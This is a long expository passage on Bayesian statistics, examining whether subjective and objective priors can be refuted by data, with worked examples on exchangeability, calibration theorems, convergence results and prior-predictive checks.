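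Being free to change a prior also causes problems. The statistician David Cox agreed that changing a prior after seeing data is not inherently inconsistent, but warned that hindsight can make even very surprising effects look plausible. Another statistician, Stephen Senn, notes a problem that arises even when nobody changes anything. Suppose one analyst would keep a prior whatever the data showed, while a colleague with the same prior would have replaced it if the data had looked odd. If the data look ordinary, both report the same posterior, although the colleague's prior was only provisional and justifies less confidence. Senn thinks that de Finetti's theory, taken seriously, does not allow anyone to discard a prior and start again.

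The statistician I. J. Good recommended doing the rethinking beforehand, by imagining every possible result and choosing a prior that would be acceptable in each case. Fifty yes-or-no observations can form about 10¹⁵ different sequences, and Good conceded that people might sometimes have to change a prior after seeing the actual results.

### Twenty zeros, twenty ones, ten zeros

Gelman and Hennig's example shows how much a person can commit to without noticing. Fifty observations arrive as 20 zeros, then 20 ones, then 10 zeros. Suppose these are patients' outcomes in order of treatment, with 1 meaning recovery. Almost anyone would suspect that something, such as the batch of the drug, had changed twice.

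A person who judged the patients exchangeable beforehand cannot act on a suspicion that the order of the results matters. With a flat prior, 20 recoveries and 30 failures give a Beta(21,31) posterior, and the probability that the next patient recovers is 21/52, or about 0.40. The results switched only twice in 50 patients, and the last 10 patients all failed to recover, but the forecast would be the same if the 20 recoveries had been scattered at random.

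The order is very surprising by the person's own standards. There are about 47 trillion ways to arrange 20 ones among 50 places, and under exchangeability they are all equally probable. Only 50 of them have three runs or fewer, where a run is an unbroken series of identical results. Of these, 29 consist of zeros, ones and zeros again, 19 consist of ones, zeros and ones, and 2 have a single switch. Given 20 recoveries, the probability of so few runs is therefore about one in a trillion.

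Yet the person cannot drop the assumption by applying Bayes's theorem, which moves probability from hypotheses that predicted the data badly to hypotheses that predicted them better. If exchangeability has a probability of 1, every alternative has a probability of 0, and the theorem cannot raise it. The person can say only that something very improbable has happened, and every other order would have been just as improbable.

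### A weight of one in a million

In the published discussion of Gelman and Hennig's paper, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers objected that subjectivists are stuck with a model only if they treat every other model as impossible. The same 50 results show how much difference it makes to give another model even a tiny probability.

An obvious alternative to exchangeability is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each result depends on the one before. The chain has two unknown numbers, the probability of switching from 0 to 1 and the probability of switching from 1 to 0. Suppose the person gives each of them a flat prior and gives the first result a probability of one half. In the data, a 0 was followed by another 0 on 28 occasions and by a 1 once. A 1 was followed by another 1 on 19 occasions and by a 0 once. The probability of the whole sequence under the Markov chain is therefore

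½ × ∫ a(1−a)²⁸ da × ∫ b(1−b)¹⁹ db = ½ × 1/870 × 1/420 = 1/730,800

Under exchangeability with a flat prior, it is

∫ θ²⁰(1−θ)³⁰ dθ = 1/(51 × 47 trillion), or about 1/(2.4 × 10¹⁵)

Dividing one by the other gives a Bayes factor of about 3.3 billion in favor of the Markov chain. If the person had given the chain a prior weight of only one in a million, the odds would now be about 3,300 to 1 in its favor. Under the chain, the probability that the next patient recovers is (1+1)/(29+2) = 2/31, or about 0.06.

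| Prior weight on the Markov chain | Weight after 50 results | Probability that the next patient recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.97% | 0.06 |
| One in a billion | 77% | 0.14 |
| One in a trillion | 0.3% | 0.40 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.40 |

With a weight of one in a trillion, the person still forecasts 0.40 after 50 results. More results of the same kind would eventually change the forecast, but if the weight were zero, no number of results would change it.

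Both Wagenmakers's view and that of Gelman and Hennig can be right. A person who gives the Markov chain a weight of one in a million has not strictly judged the patients exchangeable, because the order of the results then slightly affects their probability. A person who does judge them exactly exchangeable cannot take that judgment back. Nobody has to make it, but analysts do whenever they use an exchangeable model without including an alternative.

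Lindley advised against giving probability zero to anything logically possible. He named this Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The experts in O'Hagan's workshop broke the rule when they accepted a distribution that gave probability zero to any large fall in the rate of illness.

Following the rule does not always produce a useful posterior. In the same discussion, Henry Wynn imagines being almost certain that his keys are on his desk, with the remaining probability spread evenly over other places. If the keys are not there, Bayes's theorem spreads his probability evenly over everywhere else, leaving him more uncertain than before he looked. Wynn thinks the sensible response is to stop and try to remember where he last saw them. He would then be learning by reflection, which the theorem does not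 cover.

### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Cromwell's rule protects only the hypotheses that a person can list. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes proper precautions and 20% in one that doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive.

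The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, for a careless one. If the inspector started with even odds, Bayes's theorem makes the careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable. But the result is very improbable for a careless kitchen too, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, a possibility she had never considered. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) explains that, for a standard Bayesian, a hypothesis formulated later has a probability of zero and keeps it forever.

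The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should include a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", in every list. This obeys Cromwell's rule, but Bayes's theorem requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how probable five positive tests are under an explanation nobody has thought of. Shimony therefore gave the catch-all no numerical weight.

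Wenmackers and Romeijn developed this idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which has two main versions. In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but these stay in the formulas as symbols without numerical values. When a new hypothesis appears, the person gives it a numerical prior taken from the catch-all's share, then applies Bayes's theorem to the evidence already collected. If the inspector decides that contaminated strips should have had a prior of 1%, with the rest divided evenly between the two kinds of kitchen, the five positive tests raise that probability to 98% among the explanations on her list.

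In the silent version, the person ignores the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the current list. They give a new hypothesis whatever probability they now think it deserves and scale down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. If the inspector is 90% sure that the strips were contaminated, the careless kitchen drops to a probability of about 10% but is still 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. Lindley called this kind of step "extending the conversation". *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) presents it as a reason not to worry about leaving a model out, because adding a model does not change the ratios between the old models' probabilities.

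Both versions let the inspector choose a number after she has seen the data, and the old ratios do not determine what it should be. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a rule that gives a new hypothesis H a prior of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that simply lists 50 irregular results needs about 50 bits, so its prior is about one in 10¹⁵. A fair coin would produce those 50 results with about the same probability, so the low prior cancels the hypothesis's apparent success. The rule is a good defense against hypotheses made to fit the data, but K depends on the programming language, and no procedure can calculate it in general. The rule also replaces personal belief with a formula, which a subjectivist has no reason to accept.

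Openness to new hypotheses creates another danger, even when the true hypothesis is already on the list. With a fixed list, the person's forecasts would be certain to approach those of the true hypothesis as data accumulated. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that every version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses this guarantee. New hypotheses can keep arriving that fit the results so far closely but are wrong about what comes next. If each receives a substantial probability on arrival, the person may never settle on the truth.

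Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a form of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and stipulating that past data neither support nor undermine a new hypothesis. They set its likelihood for those data equal to the probability that the person had already assigned to them. Under this rule, the five positive tests would not support the inspector's suspicion about the strips, and she would have to collect new evidence, perhaps by testing a dish that she knows to be clean. Collecting new evidence is sound scientific practice, but the rule excludes the inference that Wenmackers and Romeijn set out to explain.

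These proposals weaken step 4 of Gelman and Hennig's argument, since the first prior no longer has to cover every possibility. But they do not make the prior refutable, because they specify how to add a hypothesis and not when to look for one. An inspector who never thinks of the strips can therefore remain convinced that the kitchen is careless without breaking any rule.

### Popper's sense of falsification

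The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. "All swans are white" rules out a black swan, so one black swan refutes it. A prior that follows Cromwell's rule rules out nothing, so no observation can contradict it in this sense.

Priors that break the rule can sometimes fail Popper's test. If a doctor is certain that every patient will recover and one does not, the doctor's prior gave that result a predictive probability of zero. Bayes's theorem would then require division by zero, so the doctor has no posterior. Subjectivists advise against the very priors that a single observation can refute. In the 20-20-10 example, by contrast, the person gave probability zero to a hypothesis, not to the data, so the calculation ran without any sign of trouble and produced a forecast of 0.40.

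Observations cannot strictly refute any hypothesis that gives only probabilities, so this problem is not unique to subjective priors. A fair coin can land heads 50 times in a row, though the probability is about one in 10¹⁵. Popper acknowledged this problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* and proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations.

A frequentist can follow that advice by announcing in advance that three runs or fewer in 50 results will count against exchangeability, the assumption that order doesn't matter. The threshold is a convention, but it conflicts with nothing else in the frequentist's method. If a subjectivist who is certain of exchangeability adopts the same threshold, three runs or fewer would require dropping the assumption, while Bayes's theorem would require keeping it. The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay made this objection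 to falsificationist Bayesians, arguing that rejecting a model makes no sense for a Bayesian who has not given up coherence. In their reply, Gelman and Hennig accepted that the position has logical holes and quoted Gelman's earlier remark that "there is no available coherent alternative".

Even falsificationist Bayesians rarely do what Popper described. Matthew Moores, a statistician, pointed out in the discussion that falsification would mean abandoning an inadequate model and starting from scratch, whereas Gelman finds where a model fits badly and improves it. Gelman and Hennig agreed that this is closer to the view of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists usually revise their theories in response to failures.

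### What the data can still change

Evidence still changes a subjectivist's beliefs. The doctor's expected success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.64 after only 10 patients. If 100 patients out of 100 had recovered, the doctor's probability that the rate is below one half would be about one in 10²⁹. Data can all but eliminate a hypothesis if the prior also includes one that predicts the data better, but they cannot show that the person was wrong to start with those particular weights.

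The argument also allows criticism of a prior for reasons other than incoherence and faulty elicitation. A prior can predict worse than somebody else's, and *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, by Quentin Gronau and Wagenmakers on Bayesian Spectacles, proposes measuring this with Bayes factors. Dawid even suggested that Bayesians with a record of poor calibration should adjust their future priors, even though this would violate coherence.

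The philosopher Jan Sprenger rejects the argument's starting point. He doubts that any Bayesian statistician's prior matches their actual degrees of belief, since they usually know that the model is an idealization. On his account, a prior represents what the person would believe if the model were true. A person can then abandon exchangeability after the 50 results without contradiction, because they only supposed it for the calculation. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that this view fits statistical practice, and that those who hold it usually require coherence only while the model stays the same.

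Gelman and Hennig agree with Sprenger that priors rarely match beliefs completely. But Sprenger's account gives up much of what de Finetti wanted. If the 0.40 forecast holds only on the supposition that the patients are exchangeable, it is no longer the price at which the person would bet on the next patient. The betting arguments apply only to prices people would accept, so they no longer give the person a reason to trust the forecast.

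### Objectivist priors have the same difficulty

Gelman and Hennig argue that observations still could not refute a prior if a rule gave everybody the same one. An objectivist prior represents what a given body of information makes plausible, and like a subjective prior, it is not a claim about how the data will turn out. Its link with observations is even weaker than a subjective prior's, because the objectivist derives it from a logical analysis of the situation instead of from bets on future events.

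Objectivists also disagree on the rule for choosing a prior. When the analyst knows nothing about a success rate, some recommend the flat Beta(1,1), others Beta(½,½), and others the limiting case Beta(0,0). After 7 successes in 10 trials, these priors give expected rates of 0.67, 0.68 and 0.70. The differences are small here, but no number of successes or failures could settle which prior correctly represented ignorance.

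The analyst still has to provide for everything before seeing any data. Jaynes's method for handling outliers, which are observations far from the rest, requires a model for good data, another for bad data, priors for both, and a probability for every possible number of bad observations. Gelman and Hennig doubt that vague knowledge, such as having seen a few outliers in similar studies, can determine such precise numbers objectively. Jaynes himself admitted that constructing objective priors from all the available information was an unsolved problem.

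Other people can criticize an objectivist prior by finding a mistake in its derivation or pointing to information it leaves out. According to Gelman and Hennig, objectivists are more driven than subjectivists to justify their priors by clear and general principles. But an objectivist who is certain of exchangeability because the available information doesn't distinguish one patient from another also has to forecast 0.40 after 20 zeros, then 20 ones, then 10 zeros.

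## Will enough data expose a bad prior or make it irrelevant?

Even if no observation can refute a prior, a person might discover that hers is bad because her forecasts keep going wrong, or she might gather enough data that it no longer matters. Theorems support both possibilities, but most of them show only what a person must believe about her own future, given the prior she already has.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects a good record

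Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), imagines a forecaster who states each day the probability of rain tomorrow. Before each forecast she knows everything that has happened so far, including whether it rained after her earlier forecasts. She calculates every forecast by conditioning a single prior over all possible weather histories on what she knows. Dawid assumes only that this prior is coherent.

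Someone now checks her record on a selection of days, such as all days, every day that followed rain, or every day on which she said about 30%. The checker must decide whether to include a day before learning that day's weather, since otherwise they could simply pick the dry ones. Let pₖ be the proportion of selected days up to day k on which it rained, and fₖ her average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the selection never runs out of days, the forecaster gives probability 1 to

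pₖ − fₖ → 0

So she is certain that, in the long run, it will rain on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. By the same theorem, she is certain that 75% of her 75% credible intervals will contain the true value.

The proof treats forecasts as fair bets. If she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, the error is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, the expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, whatever has happened before. Dawid divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on, then adds the results. No error has a variance above ¼, so the variance of the total never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A running total of fair bets with bounded variance (a kind of martingale) converges to a finite limit with probability 1, and a standard lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the errors shrinks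 to zero.

This has strange consequences when the forecaster's record is bad. Suppose she also states a median for each day's highest temperature. By definition, she gives a probability of one half to a temperature above the median, whatever has happened so far, so she must treat the days above and below as independent tosses of a fair coin. The temperature then exceeds her median on 80 of the first 100 days. She had given 80 or more such days a probability of about one in 1.8 billion, and anyone else would conclude that her medians are too low. But she still gives a probability of one half to tomorrow's temperature exceeding tomorrow's median, so she has to attribute the 80 days to chance, as she would 8,000 days in 10,000.

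She can learn about the weather and remain coherent. If her prior allows for an unusually warm summer, a run of hot days will raise her later medians. The theorem applies to the error that remains after she has made every adjustment her prior provides for, and that error is the evidence that would reveal a bad prior.

Gelman and Hennig's example of 50 patients shows what such evidence can look like. A person with a flat prior who was certain of exchangeability would forecast a recovery with probability (r+1)/(n+2) after r recoveries in n patients. Her forecasts for the 20 patients who came directly after a recovery would average 0.33, but 19 of them recovered. She is certain that this gap will close eventually, but if a Markov chain produced the results, the gap never will. Dawid points out that checking her forecasts for all patients together is a much weaker test, because they follow the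 running proportion of recoveries.

### Can she correct her own forecasts?

If it rains on only 20% of the days on which she says 30%, the obvious remedy is to recalibrate and say 20% instead. Some decision analysts tried to justify this by treating all the events to which she would give 30% as exchangeable, so that she can learn about the next one from the earlier ones.

Dawid showed that recalibrating is incoherent for forecasts with feedback. A forecaster who gives 30% for tomorrow has already taken her whole record into account, so if she changed it to 20%, she would be giving two probabilities to one event on the same evidence. Recalibrating also wouldn't guarantee good results on other selections of days.

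Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Poor calibration is common and no realistic forecaster would rule it out, yet a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero, which conflicts with Cromwell's rule. He wrote that this had shaken his confidence in the theory. He recommended that a forecaster treat her prior like forecasting software, using it while it works and replacing it when it doesn't. She would choose in advance an event to which the prior gives almost no probability, such as bad calibration over a long period, and distrust the prior if that event occurred. Dawid admitted that this procedure is incoherent, that he knew of no clear principles for applying it, and that it doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

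In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Kadane found the theorem reasonable. He argued that someone with a complete prior has already decided how to respond to every future observation and every new meteorological theory, so she has no obvious reason to change anything now. He also noted that no finite record determines what happens in the long run. But Kadane conceded that nobody could elicit such a prior, which weakens his defense as a guide to practice. A real forecaster has only a rough approximation to one, and 80 hot days in 100 are good evidence that the approximation is poor.

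Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some clever prior could monitor its own record and stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), disproved this in half a page:

1. Take any prior and the daily forecasts that follow from it.
2. Imagine an opponent who controls the weather and knows each forecast x. The opponent makes it rain with probability x + ½ if x is at most ½, and with probability 1 − x if x is larger.
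3. The opponent's probability never equals x. When the forecast is 30% it rains 80% of the time, and when the forecast is 80% it rains 20% of the time.
4. In the long run, the proportion of rainy days among those with any given forecast therefore differs from that forecast.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes an even simpler opponent, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Forecasters can beat some opponents by choosing forecasts at random, such as an opponent who must act before seeing the draw. But a number drawn at random is not a degree of belief, so this does not help a subjectivist. Oakes ruled out only a guarantee of calibration on every possible sequence. Real weather does not react to forecasts, and the forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee were well calibrated on some kinds of interval.

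Many calibration studies, such as those using general-knowledge questions, gave people no feedback between questions. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that the theory is quite different without feedback, because a coherent person then expects to be well calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if she regards them as independent.

Suppose she gives 70% to each of 100 answers. She thinks she is equally likely to know the subject well and get 90% right or to know it badly and get 50% right. Her 70% is coherent, but she expects to get about 90% or 50% right, not 70%. If someone marks 50 answers and finds 25 right, then by Bayes's theorem her probability for each of the rest becomes almost exactly 50%. So without feedback, recalibration can be coherent, provided that her prior already included doubts about her own knowledge. Kadane and Lichtenstein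 did not think this invalidated the findings of widespread overconfidence, though they suspected that training people to be calibrated might be misplaced effort.

### How data wash out a prior

The other hope is that the prior will not matter for long. Suppose a pessimist about a treatment holds a Beta(2,18) prior, with a mean of 0.1, and an enthusiast holds Beta(18,2), with a mean of 0.9. After s successes in n patients, their posterior means are (2+s)/(20+n) and (18+s)/(20+n), which differ by 16/(20+n) whatever s is. The table shows what happens if 30% of patients recover.

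| Patients | Pessimist's mean | Enthusiast's mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 1,580 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

After 300 patients the two means are within 0.05 of each other, but each posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.025, so the means are still two standard deviations apart. If a hospital requires a rate above 0.3 to adopt the treatment, the pessimist gives that a probability of about 31% and the enthusiast about 92%. This disagreement fades with more patients, because the gap between the means shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation only in proportion to 1/√n. At 1,580 patients the gap is less than one standard deviation.

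The number of patients needed to bring two people's estimates together depends on how firmly they hold their prior opinions. Beta(20,180) and Beta(180,20) have the same means as Beta(2,18) and Beta(18,2) but ten times the weight. With these stronger priors, the posterior means differ by 160/(200+n) after n patients, so it takes 3,000 patients to reduce the difference to 0.05.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

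Savage used results of this kind in 1954 to answer the complaint that subjective statistics is unfit for science. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) explains that he considered a finite group of people with a finite list of hypotheses, none of which anyone considers impossible. Each hypothesis gives different probabilities to the data. As the people share a growing random sample, they all become almost certain of the true hypothesis.

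Joseph Doob's theorem of 1953 covers a much wider range of hypotheses. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, list its conditions:

- The prior is countably additive. This means that if infinitely many events exclude one another and one can list them in order, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- The hypothesis concerns the endless sequence of observations, so that anyone who saw the whole sequence would know whether the hypothesis was true.
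- The prior supplies a probability for the hypothesis after every finite set of results, and the person updates by Bayes's theorem.

The person then gives probability 1 to the claim that her posterior probability for the hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions also merge. Suppose two people see the same observations, have countably additive priors, and agree on which events have probability zero. Each is then certain that

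max |P₁(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − P₂(E | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0

where the maximum (strictly, the least upper bound) is over every event E, including events that depend on the whole infinite future. The pessimist and the enthusiast meet the conditions, because both give positive density to every rate between 0 and 1. A doctor with a Beta(2,2) prior and a colleague who is certain that the rate is exactly one half do not. The colleague gives probability 1 to a long-run proportion of exactly one half, and the doctor gives it probability 0.

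Cisewski and colleagues suggest that people with such a disagreement should each give the other's opinion some weight, however small, and then look at the evidence. This is the same remedy as giving the Markov chain one chance in a million. The theorem is also limited in how large a group it can reconcile at once. The posteriors from any two beta priors will eventually merge, but after any number of patients there are still two beta priors so firm that the data have barely moved them.

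In both Doob's theorem and Blackwell and Dubins's, the probability 1 is the person's own. A doctor who is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time is also certain that she will converge on the truth, because she believes she already knows it. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) describes a stronger result that David Freedman proved in 1963. Suppose that observations are independent, with fixed chances and a finite number of possible outcomes. If the prior gives positive probability to every interval around the true chances, however small, then the posterior will concentrate around them with probability 1 according to the true chances. So if patients really are independent and the treatment has a fixed success rate, data will eventually correct both the pessimist and the enthusiast, as long as their priors meet this condition.

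### Where the prior survives

More data will not correct a prior that breaks Cromwell's rule by excluding the truth. If a doctor is certain that the rate is at least 0.5 when it is really 0.3, her posterior will concentrate near 0.5, and she will grow more confident as she sees more patients. Gong and colleagues give a subtler example, a person who is certain that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no results is exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, she is also certain that the proportion of successes will converge, and she will stay certain even if it never does.

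Priors also survive when the data can't distinguish between the hypotheses. In Belot's example, someone hears the results of tossing a coin that favors either heads or tails by two to one, and must work out which side it favors and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but provide no evidence about the denomination, so the prior for the denomination never changes.

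A more practical case is a hospital that gives patients a drug but may not record every recovery. If the records show recoveries in 30% of patients, the true recovery rate could be 30% with complete records or 60% with half the recoveries missing. One doctor may think the first explanation is four times as probable as the second, and another may think the reverse. After a million patients, they will agree about the next entry in the records, but each will still hold their original four-to-one odds about the drug's true recovery rate. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which concerns only predictions of observable events.

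Small samples are a more ordinary obstacle. All these theorems concern an endless series of observations, and Doob's theorem provides no indication of how many are enough. Analysts tend to elicit priors when data are scarce, which is when the prior matters most.

A large total number of observations also doesn't help if the model has many unknown quantities. Suppose a study follows 10,000 patients in 1,000 hospitals, with 10 patients in each, and the analyst wants a separate success rate for each hospital. If the analyst treats the rates as unrelated, the data for each posterior come from only 10 patients, and the pessimist and the enthusiast disagree about each hospital as much as they did after 10 patients in the table. Priors that link the hospitals reduce the problem, but then the analyst needs a prior for how similar the hospitals are.

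Even a prior that excludes nothing may never lead to the truth when infinitely many quantities are unknown. Belot reports Freedman's results for observations with infinitely many possible values, such as counts with no upper limit. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the first, yet leads to certainty about the second when the first is true. Some priors always lead to the truth in this problem, but in a topological sense most priors that exclude nothing fail almost everywhere.

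Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that this kind of trouble can arise in a natural problem, estimating a fixed quantity from measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution. With some reasonable-looking priors on that distribution, the posterior can concentrate on wrong values no matter how many measurements are collected. For models with a fixed, finite number of parameters that the data can identify, the rule of thumb is that the posterior will converge on the true values if the prior excludes no region of possible values. Even when the estimates converge, a Bayes factor can depend heavily on the prior in a very large sample.

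### Does coherence make overconfidence compulsory?

A Bayesian who meets Doob's conditions is certain that their beliefs will converge to the truth, even on problems where there is good reason to expect failure. Belot calls this certainty "orgulity", an old word for pride, and regards it as a serious defect in the Bayesian account of rationality.

In Belot's main example, a person sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it eventually settles into a pattern that repeats forever. No finite number of digits can settle this, because any beginning could continue either way. Belot therefore thinks it reasonable to keep an open mind, by which he means that whatever the person has seen, some further digits would bring her probability that the sequence repeats to at least one half, and others would bring it below one half.

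Suppose she gives probability ½ to digits that come from tossing a fair coin. She divides the other ½ among all the eventually repeating sequences, arranged in a list that begins with "all zeros", and gives 90% of it to the first, 9% to the second, 0.9% to the third, and so on. Someone who chooses the digits can then keep her changing her mind:

1. They show her ten zeros. The probability of ten zeros from a fair coin is 1/1,024, so she becomes more than 99.8% sure that the sequence repeats.
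2. Each digit after that contradicts whichever listed sequence she currently thinks most probable. Every such digit cuts the weight of the repeating sequences at least tenfold and the weight of the coin by half. After at most five of them, her probability that the sequence repeats is below one half.
3. They now follow one of the listed sequences that still fits. Its weight stays the same while the coin's weight halves with each digit, so her probability eventually rises above one half again.
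4. They return to step 2, and continue like this forever.

Belot proves that, for any open-minded prior, the sequences that make the person keep changing her mind forever are typical in a topological sense. This sense can be explained as a game in which two players take turns adding a block of digits to a growing sequence. A property is typical if the player who goes second can always force the finished sequence to have it. Here, the second player can always add enough digits to make the person change her mind twice more. Yet by Doob's theorem, she must give probability zero to the set of all sequences on which she would fail to converge to the truth.

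Belot objects that Bayesians are not allowed to expect failure on this problem. He does not blame them for the failure itself, because every other open-minded method fails too. A person choosing a prior can see that each candidate would fail on infinitely many sequences, and that changing the prior only changes which ones. She might reasonably think she has some chance of encountering a sequence on which her prior fails. Once she adopts the prior, coherence and countable additivity require her to assign that outcome a probability of zero.

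Cisewski, Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that topology is a bad guide to what people should believe. In an endless series of yes-or-no results, it is typical in Belot's sense for the proportion of successes to swing forever, coming as close as you like to 0 and then to 1. Anyone who gave probability zero to everything untypical would have to be certain of such swings, and no data could change their mind. Even the ordinary belief that a fair coin will land heads half the time in the long run means being certain that something untypical will happen. They argue that a better test of modesty is whether people with different opinions could settle their disagreements by sharing evidence, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

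This is a strong objection to using topology as a standard for priors, but it does not fully answer Belot, who never stated that standard. Cisewski and colleagues reconstructed it from his examples. His complaint depends only on the weaker claim that a person may have some doubt about her own success, and it is hard to see why rationality should forbid that.

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2016) replies that only Bayesians who insist on countable additivity have to be so confident. Neither de Finetti nor Savage required it. Without it, a person may, for example, give every number in a lottery over all the whole numbers probability zero and still be certain that some number will win.

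In Elga's example, a person gives probability one half to each of two hypotheses about a coin. Under the first, the coin will behave in every finite series of tosses as if it landed heads 10% of the time, but its long-run proportion of heads is 90%. The second swaps the two percentages. If she sees about 10% heads, she becomes nearly certain that the long-run proportion is 90%. If the coin keeps landing heads 10% of the time, she converges on the wrong answer. Elga argues that she is coherent in de Finetti's sense and gives a positive probability to failing in this way.

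Cisewski and colleagues don't think this person is humble. Her prior is equivalent to believing that the coin will change its behavior at a moment chosen by the lottery over whole numbers. After any number of tosses, she is certain that the change is still to come, and so is confident that her current answer is right. They agree with Elga that some priors of this kind allow for failure. But in their own example, where the coin is fair until the change, the person learns nothing from any number of tosses, and her probability stays at one half.

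Gong and colleagues add that admitting a chance of failure may make no practical difference. If a person's probability always approaches 0 or 1, whether or not the answer is true, she can't tell correct certainty from mistaken certainty and will act the same way on both. Elga's reply shows that coherence alone does not force a subjectivist to be certain of success, but it doesn't supply a prior that anyone would want to use.

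Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability* (2024), leaves aside whether Belot is right and asks how often his problem arises. Her results are for countably additive priors that give positive probability to every finite series of results:

- If finite data can approximate the unknown quantity as closely as one likes, the person converges to the truth on every sequence. An example is whether the first 20 patients all recover.
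- If finite data could confirm a hypothesis for good or refute it for good, convergence is typical as well as certain by the person's own lights. An example is whether any patient will ever suffer liver damage. The same is true of questions that a person could settle in the limit, after changing her mind only finitely often.
- Among more complicated questions, there are always some on which success is untypical. Belot's question belongs to this group.

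The doctor's ordinary question, whether the long-run success rate is below one half, is also one of the difficult ones. On a typical sequence the proportion of successes never settles, and the posterior from a flat prior swings with it. Few people would call the doctor arrogant for ignoring such sequences, so failure in Belot's sense is not always a reason to worry. If she did worry, she could add a hypothesis that predicts the swings and give it some weight, as with the Markov chain. But Doob's theorem would apply to the new prior too, and she would again be certain of reaching the truth.

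## Can a prior be tested after all?

A coherent person always expects her own prior to succeed, so a real test of it has to come from outside her beliefs. Several statisticians think that comparing a prior's predictions with what happened provides such a test.

### Predictive checks

In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed comparing the data with the prior predictive distribution, which describes the results an analyst expected before seeing any data. If the result lies far in the tails of that distribution, the analyst has reason to doubt the assumptions behind it.

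Suppose a researcher's prior for the size of an effect is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She then takes one measurement, with a standard error of 1, and gets 5. By her own assumptions, the measurement is the sum of the true effect and an error, each with a variance of 1, so its prior predictive distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The probability of a result at least as far from 0 as 5 is

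2 × [1 − Φ(5/√2)] = 0.0004

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. She had given such an extreme result a chance of about 1 in 2,500.

Her posterior doesn't show this. It is normal with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.71, which gives a 95% credible interval from 1.1 to 3.9. The interval excludes both 0, the center of her prior, and 5, her only measurement. Its width doesn't depend on the result, so she would have been equally confident after measuring 0.1. A reader who saw only the posterior would think it was an ordinary, fairly precise estimate.

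Penn's software for clinical trials runs this check on a prior and an interim result. It also expresses the tail probability in bits, as −log₂(p). The researcher's 0.0004 is 11.3 bits, so her measurement was about as surprising under her prior as 11 heads in a row from a fair coin. For the oncologist's prior, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, 18 responses in 40 patients give a tail probability of 0.43, which is no cause for concern. By default, the software reports a conflict below 0.05. That threshold is a convention, and someone whose prior matches her beliefs exactly should expect to fall below it about one time in 20.

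Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, use a version that also works for counts. They add up the prior predictive probabilities of all results no more probable than the one observed. In one of their examples, the prior for a success rate is Beta(5,20), with a mean of 0.2, and 9 of 10 trials succeed. Only 9 and 10 successes are that improbable, and their probabilities add up to 0.0001. The table gives the same calculation for the priors applied earlier to the doctor's ten patients.

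| Prior | Prior mean | Tail probability of 9 successes in 10 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Beta(14,1) | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Beta(200,200) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Beta(5,20) | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |

The flat prior gives each of the 11 possible results the same probability, so its tail probability is 1 whichever result occurs. Evans and Moshonov regard this as a necessary feature of a prior meant to carry no information. It also lets an analyst always pass the check by choosing a vague prior.

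### Is the fault in the prior or in the model?

A small tail probability shows that the prior and the likelihood together predicted badly, but either could be responsible. *A limit result for the prior predictive* criticizes Box's method for mixing a check of the prior with a check of the model in this way.

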